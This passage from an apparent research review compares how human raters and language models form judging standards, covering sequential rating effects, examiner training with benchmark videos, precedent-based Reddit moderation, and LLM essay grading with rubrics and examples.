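The largest of these studies, *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017), found assimilation. It analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to short English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, so any runs of good essays arose by chance. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of the rater's previous nine scores that were high (16 or more out of 20). They adjusted for the student's results elsewhere in the test and for how severe the rater was overall.

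An essay that followed nine high scores had an expected score 1.788 points higher than one that followed none, but runs of nine occurred in only 0.2% of cases. The more ordinary difference between following one high score and following four added about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. The effect of going from none to nine ranged from almost nothing for some raters to 4.5 points for the most susceptible. It was smaller for experienced raters and larger for those whose scores more often differed enough from a colleague's to need a third opinion.

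Some of this could also come from raters being generous for half an hour at a time, since the researchers again measured the preceding candidates by the same rater's scores. But the observational study of British doctors and Alberta applicants had the same weakness and still found contrast, so temporary generosity can't be the whole explanation.

The direction of the effect may depend on how similar the items are. *Sequential effects in preference decision* explains its own assimilation effect with a theory that people who focus on what two things have in common tend to judge them alike. The Chinese essays all described the same series of pictures in as few as 60 words, so neighbouring essays must often have looked much the same. The scripted videos showed doctors of obviously different ability. Similarity would also explain Keele's result if ordinary students at one station fall between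 those extremes and the two effects roughly cancel out.

Workload may also matter. The essay raters averaged more than 300 scores a day for five days, and Zhao, Andersson and colleagues think tired raters stop comparing and start scoring semi-automatically. They cite an earlier study of professional essay raters in which assimilation was weaker after longer gaps between ratings. They also suggest that confident judges assimilate more, but this fits poorly with the clinical evidence, because confidence made no difference to the contrast effect in the 2013 experiment. Nobody has varied similarity and workload separately with the same judges, so the similarity explanation is plausible but untested.

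### Teaching a standard with chosen performances

Frame-of-reference training is meant to replace each rater's own standard with a shared one. The trainer explains what each aspect of performance covers. Raters then score written or filmed examples at several levels of performance, compare their scores with experts' scores, and usually discuss the differences.

The general evidence for the training is good. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) pooled the available studies and found that it makes ratings more accurate. Edwards and colleagues put the gain at about half a standard deviation. One of the largest gains, and the kind Judge B needs, was in differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater's scores on each aspect put people in the experts' order.

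Another experiment tested the parts of the method separately. According to *Rater training*, scoring practice examples made raters more accurate, and feedback on those scores increased the gain. Raters given the explanatory content agreed more with one another but were no more accurate than a control group. Model judges in *Agreement Without Alignment* showed the same split between agreement and accuracy.

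In medicine the results are less consistent. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies. Some found that scoring improved, while others found no change or only that examiners became stricter. Watari and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, came close to comparing a rubric with a rubric plus examples. They had 36 physical therapists score three videos. One group then spent two 90-minute sessions rewatching and discussing the videos, while the other only heard an explanation of the rubric. The first group was more accurate on new videos of the same task, immediately afterwards and a month later, although raters who were already accurate did not improve. That group also spent more time on training, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards the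 examples.

Two other experiments found no benefit. Thampy and colleagues describe one in which 21 physicians scored 242 filmed physical examinations. Those who had first scored and discussed four videos in a 90-minute workshop were stricter than the others but no more accurate. In the other experiment, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect (*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*).

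Training can also produce agreement on the training examples that doesn't carry over to other performances. Crossingham, Sice and colleagues (2012), in *Development of workplace-based assessments of non-technical skills in anaesthesia*, measured agreement with a kappa for several raters. It was 0.20 when raters assessed 27 trainees in the operating theatre, 0.79 when they scored training videos, and 0.14 when they returned to theatre to assess another 40 trainees. Edwards and colleagues cite this study as finding that videos of poor, medium and good performances did not improve accuracy. The kappas measure agreement, not accuracy, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. But agreement in theatre did not increase, as it should have if the raters had learned a shared standard.

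### Benchmark videos just before the exam

The anaesthetics training may have failed because it was too general and came too early. Video-based benchmarking addresses both problems. Shortly before an OSCE, examiners score a video of a student doing the exact task they are about to examine, then see an expert panel's score and the reasons for it.

Experts have to agree on that score first. For the study by Edwards and colleagues, three of the researchers independently gave a borderline video scores between 14 and 17 out of 27, then agreed on 15 after discussion. The pass mark was 16, so their original scores fell on both sides of it.

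Examiners felt uncomfortable when their scores differed from the panel's benchmark, and either moved towards it or found a reason to dismiss it. One said that a large gap would make them wonder whether the researchers had sent the right video. Examiners were more likely to accept a benchmark if they trusted the panel and found its reasons convincing. Those who knew the panel's score in advance tended to watch more passively, so Edwards and colleagues recommend that examiners commit to their own score first. The study used interviews about how benchmarking felt and was too small to show whether it improved scoring.

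Thampy and colleagues have since tested that in a randomised trial with 171 assessors from 12 medical schools. One group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline consultation about asthma, reading the panel's explanations and discussing them. Both groups then scored two new performances without knowing that one was scripted as borderline and the other as good. Benchmarking made no difference to overall accuracy, the main outcome, but it made scores for the borderline performance more accurate and brought outlying examiners closer to the rest. These secondary outcomes are weaker evidence, but a wrong score is most likely to change a result when the performance is borderline.

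### Can chosen examples protect against accidental ones?

If examiners build their standard from whatever they have just seen, showing them well-chosen performances first should make them less dependent on chance. Gingerich and colleagues suggest that, to counter grade inflation, examiners could watch several good reference performances before the first student arrives, so that weaker skills stand out. This would deliberately create a contrast effect, which could easily go too far. In the 2011 experiment, physicians who had just watched three good performances gave failing scores to more than half of the borderline ones. Edwards and colleagues warn that benchmarks from the top or bottom of the scale could bias examiners in either direction.

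The examiners in Keele's exam had trained on videos and showed no contrast effect, which seems to support the idea. But the exam had no untrained examiners for comparison, and the clinicians in the 2015 experiment showed a strong contrast effect even though they had also been trained in assessment.

The protection from benchmarks may also wear off quickly. The 2015 experiment suggested that examiners average their recent experiences. If an examiner's standard were a simple average of everything seen that day, two benchmark videos would account for all of it for the first student, half for the third and an eighth for the fifteenth. If only the last three performances counted, the benchmarks would have no influence by the fourth student. A benchmark may have more influence than this because it comes with an expert's score and reasons. The 2026 trial can't show how quickly the protection fades,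 because its assessors scored the new performances straight after the benchmarks, with no run of strong or weak students in between.

To test directly whether benchmark videos protect examiners from the influence of recent performances, researchers could show the benchmarks to half the examiners, show everyone a run of either good or poor performances, and then have them all score the same borderline one. If the benchmarks work, the borderline scores given after good and poor runs should differ less among examiners who saw the benchmarks. Schools could also repeat the benchmarks during the exam. Keele has shown that examiners can score videos between live students, and revealing the panel's score after each video would remind them of the standard. However, this would take up examining time, and each video would be one more performance that could influence the next student's score.

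## Community moderation by written rules or by past decisions

Keele's examiners watched the same benchmark video no matter which student they assessed next. A judge with access to past decisions can instead look up the ones most like each new item, as common-law judges do with earlier cases. Online communities are a natural place to try this because their moderators produce thousands of decisions as well as a page of rules.

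The discussion site Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write the rules and remove comments that break them. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) collected removed comments from about 3,200 subreddits, along with the rules moderators cited. They found that moderators don't enforce most rules, and that enforcement of incivility rules varies widely between communities. Someone who has read only the rules may therefore have a poor idea of what moderators remove.

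### From similar cases to a verdict

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared judging by past decisions with judging by written rules, using both people and a language model as judges. One of the test comments invited readers to join a chat server for a *Hunter x Hunter* game. A judge who works from past decisions handles this comment in three steps.

Software first retrieves the 15 past comments closest in meaning to the new comment. The judge reads each one, along with what happened to it, and marks whether it applies to the new comment as a precedent. The most common decision among the marked precedents becomes the decision on the new comment. For example, if the judge marks five precedents, of which moderators removed three and kept two, the new comment is removed. In a tie, the new comment gets the same decision as the marked precedent closest to it. If the judge marks none,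 it gets the same decision as the closest of the 15 retrieved comments.

The judge therefore chooses which cases count but doesn't directly decide the outcome. This makes the precedents binding, although less strictly than in a court, because the judge can exclude an inconvenient precedent by leaving its box unticked. The model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had even less control. It received each of the 15 comments in a separate prompt, with no memory of the others, and answered only "relevant" or "not relevant".

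### Precedents against guidelines

The 2025 version of the study covers two tasks. In one, judges decided whether to keep or remove comments from the subreddits Games, Coronavirus and AmItheAsshole (where people describe personal conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong). In the other, judges rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, and tried to match the average rating of one of two groups. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been targeted by them.

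Chen and Zhang recruited 95 people who resembled the groups whose standards they had to apply. The 35 who moderated comments visited at least one of the three subreddits, and the other 60 came from a survey platform. Each person judged ten items using either precedents or written rules. For comments, the rules were the subreddit's published guidelines, and for toxicity they were a list adapted from the instructions to the original raters. The table shows how much more accurate people were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points.

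| Group | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| Coronavirus | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| Games | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

Precedents did better in all ten comparisons and significantly better in eight. The individual figures for people are uncertain, though. A strict correction for testing five groups would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and none of the results for people clearly passes that. The Coronavirus result is based on ten comments. If three people judged each comment under each condition, as planned, its gain of 23.3 percentage points amounts to seven judgements out of thirty.

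An earlier version of the study had more participants (156 crowd workers) and found smaller gains for people. Precedents raised accuracy by 10.9 points on comment moderation and by 9.6 points on deciding who was at fault in AmItheAsshole posts. Workers who used precedents also agreed with one another more, with median kappas of 0.328 and 0.131 on the two tasks, while those who used rules agreed less often than chance would predict. Some of this extra agreement comes from the method itself, because everyone starts from the same retrieved cases and anyone who rejects them all gets the same default.

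### When people could overrule the precedents

After marking the precedents, people in the 2025 study also gave their own verdict on each item, which didn't have to follow the cases they had just marked. Chen and Zhang found that in the four groups where binding precedents had beaten the rules, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than the rules (p-values from 0.27 to 0.64).

The same people had read the same cases, so the difference must have arisen after they read them. Someone might mark three removed advertisements as relevant and still vote to keep the new one. The result suggests that people often departed from precedents they had accepted, and that doing so tended to take them further from the group's standard.

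Reading similar cases may still have helped people as examples, but too modestly for a study of this size to detect. Chen and Zhang compare the free and bound verdicts each with the rules, but they don't report a direct test of free against bound. If the free verdicts were about as noisy as the bound ones, the p-values for the free verdicts correspond to gaps of roughly 3 to 9 points from the rules, in one direction or the other.

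Making precedents binding may help partly because it limits how judges can respond to a case that contradicts their judgment. Some of Keele's examiners found a reason to dismiss an unwelcome benchmark. A moderator bound by precedent can still reject a case as irrelevant, but can't accept it as relevant and then ignore it.

Precedents probably also improved accuracy by correcting how harshly or leniently people judged, which has less to do with understanding the standard. In the toxicity task, the correct answer was a group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. Each precedent gave an average of this kind, while a free verdict was one person's opinion. Someone who understood the group perfectly but tended to give extreme ratings would do better by copying the most common average. Similarly, a moderator who is too lenient will keep too many comments. Counting past decisions brings in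 the community's own severity, which corrects this kind of error, the same kind Judge A made with the geography answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the precedents also made people better at telling bad comments from good ones.

The pattern reversed in AmItheAsshole, where the free verdicts beat the rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020) and the bound ones by only 3.3. Binding people to their precedents therefore seems to have reduced the gain by about 17 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which leaves less of a gap between rules and precedents. That might explain the small gain from binding, but not why people did so well when they could decide freely. Perhaps moderators had decided similar comments differently, so a count of precedents was mostly noise, but a reader could still pick up the community's general attitude. A community that wanted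 to use this method would have to test both versions on its own decisions.

The anchor papers and benchmark videos used with essay raters and clinical examiners resemble the free condition, because the judge studies the examples and then decides. The raters with different anchors showed that these examples clearly affected judges. In four of Chen and Zhang's five groups, however, most of the measurable benefit seems to have come from a procedure for turning examples into decisions.

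The researchers couldn't run the free condition on the model because 15 cases didn't fit into a single prompt. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this condition would now be easy to run.

### How much of the gain was lookup?

If the precedents largely determine the answer, the judge may contribute little. Chen and Zhang include a nearest-neighbours baseline that uses no judge. It treats all the retrieved cases as precedents and takes the most common decision. Any advantage of the full method over this baseline must come from the judge's choice of precedents.

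They plot this baseline alongside the judges' results, but their main tests compare the judges with the rules condition. Those tests show that a judge with retrieval outperforms a judge with guidelines, but not how much the judge contributes to that result.

When only one case is retrieved, the judge has no influence on the result. If the judge marks the case as a precedent, its decision applies. If the judge rejects it, there are no precedents, so the closest case decides, and that is the same case. Chen and Zhang used the judgements they had already collected to simulate retrieving fewer cases. They found no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, and no significant difference between each number tested and the next. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the toxicity group that had never been targeted and five for Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten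 for Games. Results were erratic with one or three cases.

If careful selection produced most of the gain, accuracy should have risen more clearly as judges had more cases to choose from. The flat results suggest that lookup accounts for much of it, although samples this small could hide a moderate trend. The model was also likely to behave like the baseline because its instructions defined a past decision as relevant if the new comment had "some similarities" to the old one. Fifteen comments picked for their similarity will nearly always meet that definition.

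The researchers also calculated an upper limit on accuracy by assuming a judge who always picks the best available precedent. Such a judge is wrong only when none of the retrieved cases has the correct decision, which seldom happens with 15 cases. A person could therefore nearly always have reached the right answer by choosing precedents well, and a person with a verdict already in mind could usually have found cases to support it. The gap between the free and bound verdicts suggests that people generally didn't choose precedents to fit a verdict they already had in mind.

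### Were the guidelines a fair rival?

Chen and Zhang treat each subreddit's published guidelines as an approximation of high-quality rules. But communities write these guidelines for users, who need a short list, while moderators may need much more. Facebook's leaked internal moderation manuals ran to more than 1,400 pages, according to the earlier version of the study. A guide with definitions, exceptions and a few fixed examples might have narrowed the gap.

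The rules were at a particular disadvantage in the toxicity task because both groups used the same list, although each had its own correct answers. The precedents included the relevant group's ratings, so only the people who used them had any information about how that group differed from the other.

The comparison also doesn't equalise expert effort. Supplying fifteen relevant decisions for every new comment requires a large archive of moderators' work, while the guidelines fit on a page. An established subreddit already has this archive, so the advantage is a fair one in practice. A new community, or an expert with no past decisions on record, would have to produce them first.

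The test favoured the rules in one respect, however. The comments came from the collection by Park and colleagues, who included a removal only if the moderator had cited a rule by number or quoted its text. Every removed comment had therefore broken one of the community's written rules, at least in the moderator's opinion. Judges given the guidelines still did worse, which suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing how a community applies its rules.

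*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also found that models given a community's rules as instructions reach only moderate accuracy. They do better with rules found in almost every community, such as bans on hate speech, than with rules specific to one. The model's larger gains from precedents may therefore partly reflect how poorly it did with the rules.

### When past decisions are also the answer key

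For the comments, Chen and Zhang counted a judgement as correct if it matched what had happened on Reddit. The precedents came from the same record. If Games moderators had an unwritten habit of removing comments that criticised a popular studio, a judge who followed precedent would copy the habit and score higher than one who applied the published rules fairly.

The "keep" decisions are weaker still. Park and colleagues paired each removed comment with up to two comments from the same post that moderators had not removed. Moderators may have read and approved these comments, or may never have seen them, but the model's prompt presented each one as a moderator's decision to keep it.

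Even deliberate decisions are often disputed within a team. In two studies described in *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), moderators reviewed old comments from large discussion subreddits. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. The moderators' judgements also differed from what had happened to the comments in 26% and 28% of cases. A judge who matched the record perfectly would therefore contradict the community's moderators about a quarter of the time.

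Following the majority of several precedents can avoid some of these errors. Suppose a quarter of past decisions are wrong, independently of one another. A judge who follows a single precedent will then be misled 25% of the time, but one who follows the majority of five equally relevant precedents will be misled only about 10% of the time. However, if all the moderators share the same prejudice, their errors aren't independent, and adding precedents won't help.

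A community could also improve decisions before anyone relies on them. Koshy and colleagues' system, Venire, predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and recommends sending those to a panel that votes. In a simulation with a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. With crowd workers applying a real subreddit rule, the share sent to panels rose to 60%. Panel decisions would make better precedents, although they too can only record what the current team thinks.

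Chen and Zhang expect communities to debate and overturn bad precedents, as courts do. Their method makes this easier because it lists the cases behind each decision. A user whose comment is removed can argue that a particular precedent doesn't apply or that moderators decided it wrongly. A verdict that isn't tied to precedents may give the user nothing so specific to challenge.

### What lawyers use rules and precedents for

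The comparison with case law also suggests that an expert shouldn't have to choose between the two methods. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that rules and precedents serve different purposes and depend on each other. Rules get much of their meaning from the cases people have applied them to. Cases contain far more detail than anyone needs, and a rule indicates which details matter. Reddit's moderators already seem to work this way. According to Koshy and colleagues, teams often write or revise guidelines after an incident in which they felt a user had crossed a line.

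Legal philosophers disagree about which should come first. Suppose the five precedents for the *Hunter x Hunter* invitation are all links to chat servers, and that moderators removed three and kept two. Chen and Zhang's procedure would follow the majority and remove the invitation. Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge would look for principles that fit all or most of the past decisions, then choose the one that shows the community's practice in its best moral light. If moderators had kept links from regular members and removed those from strangers, this judge would ask whether that distinction was fair.

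Cass Sunstein favours judges reasoning by analogy and staying close to the cases. Moderators who work this way could agree on a modest principle, such as "no advertising by people who never take part", for different reasons. One might dislike spam, and another might want to protect children from strangers' chat rooms. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, and it suits teams whose members have different values.

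A judge who has only analogy, like Hart's boy in church, must guess which features of an example matter. Sunstein accepts that "one needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences" from outside the cases. In Chen and Zhang's method, the retrieval software and the judge's own sense of relevance determine which similarities count. Software that matches meaning may pair two comments about vaccines even though moderators cared only that one cited no source. A court's written opinion explains which facts decided the case, but the judges in this experiment saw only "keep" or "remove".

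Experts can show which features of a case matter by varying one at a time. Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington in which lawyers considered how an AI system should answer legal questions, including one about a mobile game company. The lawyers said what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the players were children. A language model then wrote new versions of the cases that differed only in such features, and members of the public judged the answers. If the verdict changes when only the players' ages change, age must matter.

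Caputo, who has since begun to work with the project's researchers, objects that experts choose the features and so exclude other people's views. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to represent a whole society, but less of one for an expert who wants judges to apply his or her own standard. Caputo proposes that people first choose principles and then decide concrete cases that show what those principles mean, but says the idea still needs testing.

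Combining written rules with example cases has had some success in training models to handle harmful requests. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) starts from an approach OpenAI used, in which a model learns to reason about detailed safety rules, and adds cases that show correct and incorrect behaviour. Training with these cases made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Chen and Zhang never gave their judges guidelines and precedents together, so nobody yet knows whether a moderator with both would do better than one with precedents alone.

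## Language models marking student work with rubrics, examples or both

Chen and Zhang did not compare giving a judge both criteria and examples with giving the judge only one of them. Language models make this comparison easy to run because the same model can mark the same answers under every condition without access to its earlier marks.

Zhao and colleagues began with a bare prompt and added examples, then tested a rubric separately. Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, instead removed the rubric or the examples from prompts for marking student work in a university course in Ljubljana. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* includes a similar test on school essays. Manakina and Bogdanov (2026), in *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, removed the detailed criteria from a prompt for marking essays from IELTS, an international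 test of English. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used no examples and compared short criteria with long ones.

Two other studies always included a rubric and varied the examples. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) used school-leaving exams, and *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used answers in science and teacher education. In the table, "agreement" means quadratic weighted kappa.

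| Study | Task | Model | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Short answers on data structures (Texas dataset) | GPT-4o | No examples / five random / five similar, all without a rubric | Correlation 0.64 / 0.80 / 0.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four proof questions | GPT-4o | Five similar examples, without / with a rubric | Significantly more accurate with the rubric on two questions |
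| Poličar and colleagues | Bioinformatics coursework | Six models | Rubric only / examples only / both | Too strict / too lenient / in between |
| *Automated MMI Scoring* | School essays about laughter | Llama 4 Maverick | Both / no examples / examples with a generic rubric | Agreement 0.663 / 0.503 / 0.543 |
| *Automated MMI Scoring* | School essays about patience | Llama 4 Maverick | As above | Agreement 0.638 / 0.508 / 0.561 |
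| Manakina and Bogdanov | IELTS essays | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Examples with detailed criteria / with criterion names only | Agreement 0.485 / 0.566 |
| Kucia and colleagues | American school essays, one overall score | Llama 3.1 70B | Score scale only / full guidelines | Agreement 0.533 / 0.601 |
| Kucia and colleagues | Essays by learners of English, six scores each | Llama 3.1 70B | Criterion names / full guidelines | Agreement 0.321 / 0.235 |
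| Kubesch and colleagues | Austrian school-leaving essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Rubric only / plus the most similar essay / plus the seven most similar / plus a best, average and worst essay | Agreement 0.29 / 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.46 |
| Chu and colleagues | Chemistry answers | GPT-4o-mini | Rubric with fixed examples / with similar examples | Accuracy 69% / 58% |

### What five graded answers add

The Texas dataset holds about 2,500 answers to more than 80 questions from a data structures course. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o no examples, its marks correlated at 0.64 with the instructors' marks. Five random graded answers to the same question raised this to 0.80, and the five most similar ones raised it to 0.88. The model's typical error (a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) fell from 20.6 points out of 100 to 14.9 and then to 11.7. Random examples also helped on the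 other two datasets, which cover computer networks and school science, and similar examples helped more.

Two-thirds of the rise in correlation therefore came from examples that nobody had chosen carefully. Some of that rise may have little to do with recognising good answers. The correlation seems to cover all the questions together, and instructors mark some questions more generously than others. Suppose they average 90 on one question and 60 on another, while the model gives both about 75. Seeing five marked answers to each question can bring the model's averages closer to the instructors', which raises the overall correlation even if the model still ranks the answers to each question as before.

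Similar examples can also show how to mark points that a random handful would probably miss. Five random answers to the geography lecturer's question might not mention ash, while retrieved answers about ash would show how much credit the lecturer gives that explanation.

They may also let the model simply copy a mark. If all five retrieved answers blame ash and each earned a 5, the model only has to repeat that number. This is most likely when answers are short, students make the same few mistakes, and there are plenty of graded answers to search. Copying is fine as long as the new answer matches the old ones, but it reproduces the lecturer's marking errors as well as the lecturer's standard.

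Averaging the five retrieved marks without a language model would give a baseline for judging how much copying goes on, much as Chen and Zhang's nearest-neighbours baseline counted past decisions. Zhao and colleagues compare their results with earlier marking systems but not with this baseline, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's 0.88 came from reading the new answer. Pure copying does not fit the result on the networks dataset, where the reasoning model o1-preview did slightly worse with similar examples than with random ones (0.78 against 0.81), even though the dataset has more than 200 graded answers per question and so should offer the closest matches. However, o1-preview marked only 200 answers for each dataset, and a gap that small could be noise.

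Similar examples also take more of the expert's time. Five random examples require only five graded answers per question, but for the Texas questions, retrieval chose similar answers from about 30 graded ones. A lecturer who has marked that many may have finished the class. The gain from 0.80 to 0.88 therefore matters most to a lecturer who sets the same question every year and has kept the old marks.

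### When the closest answers mislead

Answers with similar meanings can deserve different marks. *Automated MMI Scoring* describes this problem in interviews for healthcare courses, in which candidates explained how they would console a grieving friend. Software that grouped sentences by meaning put moving toward the friend in the same group as walking away.

Chu and colleagues found that examples retrieved for their similarity to the answer being marked can work less well than a fixed set. With the rubric always in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini marked 58% of chemistry answers correctly when given similar examples and 69% when given fixed ones. On teachers' answers about how to teach mathematics, the figures were 52% and 59%. Experts wrote the explanations that came with the fixed examples, while a model wrote most of those for the retrieved examples, so the explanations may account for some of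 the difference. The chemistry test also had only about 140 answers.

Their remedy is to find pairs of similar answers that earned different marks and show the model both. A model also explains why each answer deserves, for example, a 1 and not a 0 or a 2. The lecturer's long answer with no source and a low mark worked the same way. With this method, accuracy rose to 80% in chemistry and 71% in teacher education. Most of that improvement may come from searching hard for a good set of examples, since an earlier search method that ignored such pairs reached 76% and 66%. The pairs and the new explanations together seem to add another four or five points.

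Similar examples can also fail when they all have similar marks. In the interview data, 85% of the human scores were a 4, 5 or 6 out of 7, so the three most similar responses seldom showed what a poor interview looked like. On one question they gave an agreement of 0.292, compared with 0.363 for a fixed set of one low, one medium and one high response, and 0.215 for no examples. The researchers tried ten mixtures of three examples on this question, so 0.363 probably overstates the method's benefit a little. Still, a range of marks clearly mattered, as four high-scoring examples gave an agreement of only 0.212, no better than no examples, apparently because they reinforced the model's tendency to score too high.

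The results for the Austrian essays are harder to interpret. Adding the single most similar essay to the rubric raised agreement from 0.29 to 0.48, and adding a fixed set of the best, an average and the worst essay raised it to 0.46. With 101 essays, the difference between 0.48 and 0.46 is too small to mean anything. Agreement dropped to 0.38 with seven similar essays, but even that drop may partly reflect different essays. The percentages Kubesch and colleagues published only work out if they counted 78 essays in the condition with one similar essay and 99 in the condition with seven.

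Both of these studies found that the model's next score shifts towards the grade of the last example. Kubesch and colleagues had the model guess each example's grade before seeing the correct one. The model then marked too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. The Chinese essay raters' scores shifted in the same way. The problem is easier to detect in a model, because a researcher can reverse the order of the examples and have the model mark the same essay again.

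### Taking away the rubric or the examples

The Ljubljana course gives the clearest evidence of the marking errors that occur with rubrics and with examples. Teaching assistants wrote a rubric for each of 36 questions, listing the points that an answer should contain and the credit for each. The full prompt included the rubric, the correct answer and up to ten graded answers chosen to meet different combinations of those points. Poličar and colleagues removed either the rubric or the examples and compared six models' grading with that of the teaching assistants.

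Models marked too strictly with only the rubric and too leniently with only the examples. With both, their marking fell in between, which Poličar and colleagues call the best result, meaning that it was the least biased in either direction. The models agreed with the assistants on about the same share of points in all three conditions.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 decisions about whether an answer contains a required point and gets 12 wrong. With the rubric, it wrongly refuses credit ten times and wrongly gives it twice. With the examples, it does the reverse. With both, it makes six mistakes of each kind, so the class average is right even though the model has made 12 mistakes. The combination helps a lecturer who worries about the overall pass rate, but not a student whose answer the model misread.

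The study does not establish why rubrics and examples shift marks in opposite directions. One plausible reason is that models apply rubrics too literally. Poličar and colleagues warn that models can be "unpredictably pedantic", so a student who has the right idea but words it loosely may lose marks. Graded examples include loosely worded answers that earned credit, which can lead a model to accept almost anything close.

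On easy questions, the examples were enough. On hard and open-ended ones, models without the rubric did much worse, and Poličar and colleagues conclude that a rubric is essential there. They suggest that students answer easy questions in much the same way, so ten examples cover most answers, while answers to hard questions resemble none of the examples. This fits the idea that examples work partly by letting a judge match new answers to similar ones. But only four questions counted as hard and two as open-ended. The assistants had also refined the rubrics by checking GPT-4o's mistakes on the same answers later used for testing, which gave the rubric an advantage.

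Agreement on the school essays fell both without the examples and with the generic rubric, so both parts seem to be needed. However, the generic rubric still gave the model some criteria, namely the name of each trait, such as organisation or word choice, and a sentence for each level, such as "Satisfactory performance" for a 4. The figure of 0.543 for the laughter essays therefore doesn't show how well the model marks with examples alone, and the two drops don't show that examples matter more than criteria.

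The scores for individual traits are more informative. On conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, agreement for the laughter essays fell from 0.644 to 0.383 when the examples were removed, but only to 0.573 when the generic rubric replaced the detailed one. For the essays about patience, the generic rubric did slightly better on conventions than the detailed one. A model needs little help recognising a spelling mistake, but it does need a standard for how many mistakes a pupil can make and still get a 4. A graded essay shows this better than a phrase such as "minor errors". On organisation in the laughter essays, however, weakening the rubric reduced agreement more than removing the examples did.

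Zhao and colleagues tested marking proofs by mathematical induction with a rubric that listed seven steps of such a proof. Induction establishes a statement for every whole number by proving a first case and then showing that each case implies the next. Adding the rubric to five similar examples reduced GPT-4o's typical error from 17.6 to 13.7 points on the fourth question and from 16.3 to 14.9 on the third. Error on the first two questions did not change significantly. Because there were four tests, the third question's result (p = 0.03) is weak evidence, and only the fourth question's is convincing.

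The rubric also changed how the model arrived at a mark. Instead of giving each proof one overall mark, the model made seven yes-or-no decisions and added them up, and it saw the same seven decisions for each example. The human graders whose marks counted as correct had used the same seven steps. Breaking the task into the same parts as the graders may have helped as much as anything in the rubric's wording.

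### When detailed criteria make marking worse

Manakina and Bogdanov's prompts for marking IELTS essays included detailed descriptions of the four official criteria. When they deleted the descriptions but kept the criterion names and the sample essays, agreement with the official scores rose from 0.485 to 0.566, and the average error on the nine-point scale fell from 0.97 to 0.86. They suggest that the model had already learned the norms of academic essay marking during training, so the descriptions only made its marking worse.

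The size of the improvement is uncertain. A program assigned each essay to one of four prompts and gradually sent more essays to whichever prompt was doing best. The prompt in question received about 330 essays in the run with detailed criteria and about 350 in the run without. With that many essays, each agreement figure could easily be off by 0.04 either way, so a gap of 0.08 might be due to chance. Manakina and Bogdanov report that all four prompts became more accurate without the detailed criteria, but they present the study as work in progress, and it used a single model.

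Kucia and colleagues compared a short and a long marking prompt on nearly 40,000 essays, using five models. The short prompt gave only the names of the traits and the score scale, while the long one gave full descriptions of what earns each score. On essays with several separate scores, the short prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. On essays with one overall score, the long prompt did better for all five models.

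They suggest that long descriptions of several traits place competing demands on the model, while a single overall judgement benefits from a fuller description. Another reason is that a trait name such as "grammar" already conveys much of what to assess. For the single score, the short prompt named no traits and contained only an instruction to rate the essay from 1 to 6, so the guidelines could add much more.

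The long guidelines also changed how harshly the models marked. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the five, scored essays by learners of English 0.66 points too low on average with the short prompt and 0.83 too low with the long one. On essays given a single overall score, however, the guidelines reduced its harshness from 0.39 points to 0.05. Across these two kinds of essay and a third collection, the model gave ten types of score. For eight of them, its scores agreed better with the human scores under whichever prompt brought its average closer to the human average. The exceptions were grammar and conventions, where the model was about a point too harsh under either prompt.

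Much of the harm from long criteria may therefore be a shift in severity, which is the kind of error Judge A makes. A few graded essays could correct it. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such shifts from a small set of human scores and adjusting for them. Five human scores were often enough to detect the harshness on the learners' essays. A shift in severity can't easily explain the IELTS result, though, because that prompt already contained a high-scoring and a low-scoring essay.

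### How many examples?

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether many examples, perhaps hundreds, might help language models judge work. They had GPT-4o rate solutions to school maths problems twice. Without examples, the two ratings differed nearly half the time. The ratings became more consistent as the number of examples grew, up to a point. But a model had graded those examples, and a judge can be consistently wrong, so the study doesn't show that the ratings came any closer to an expert's.

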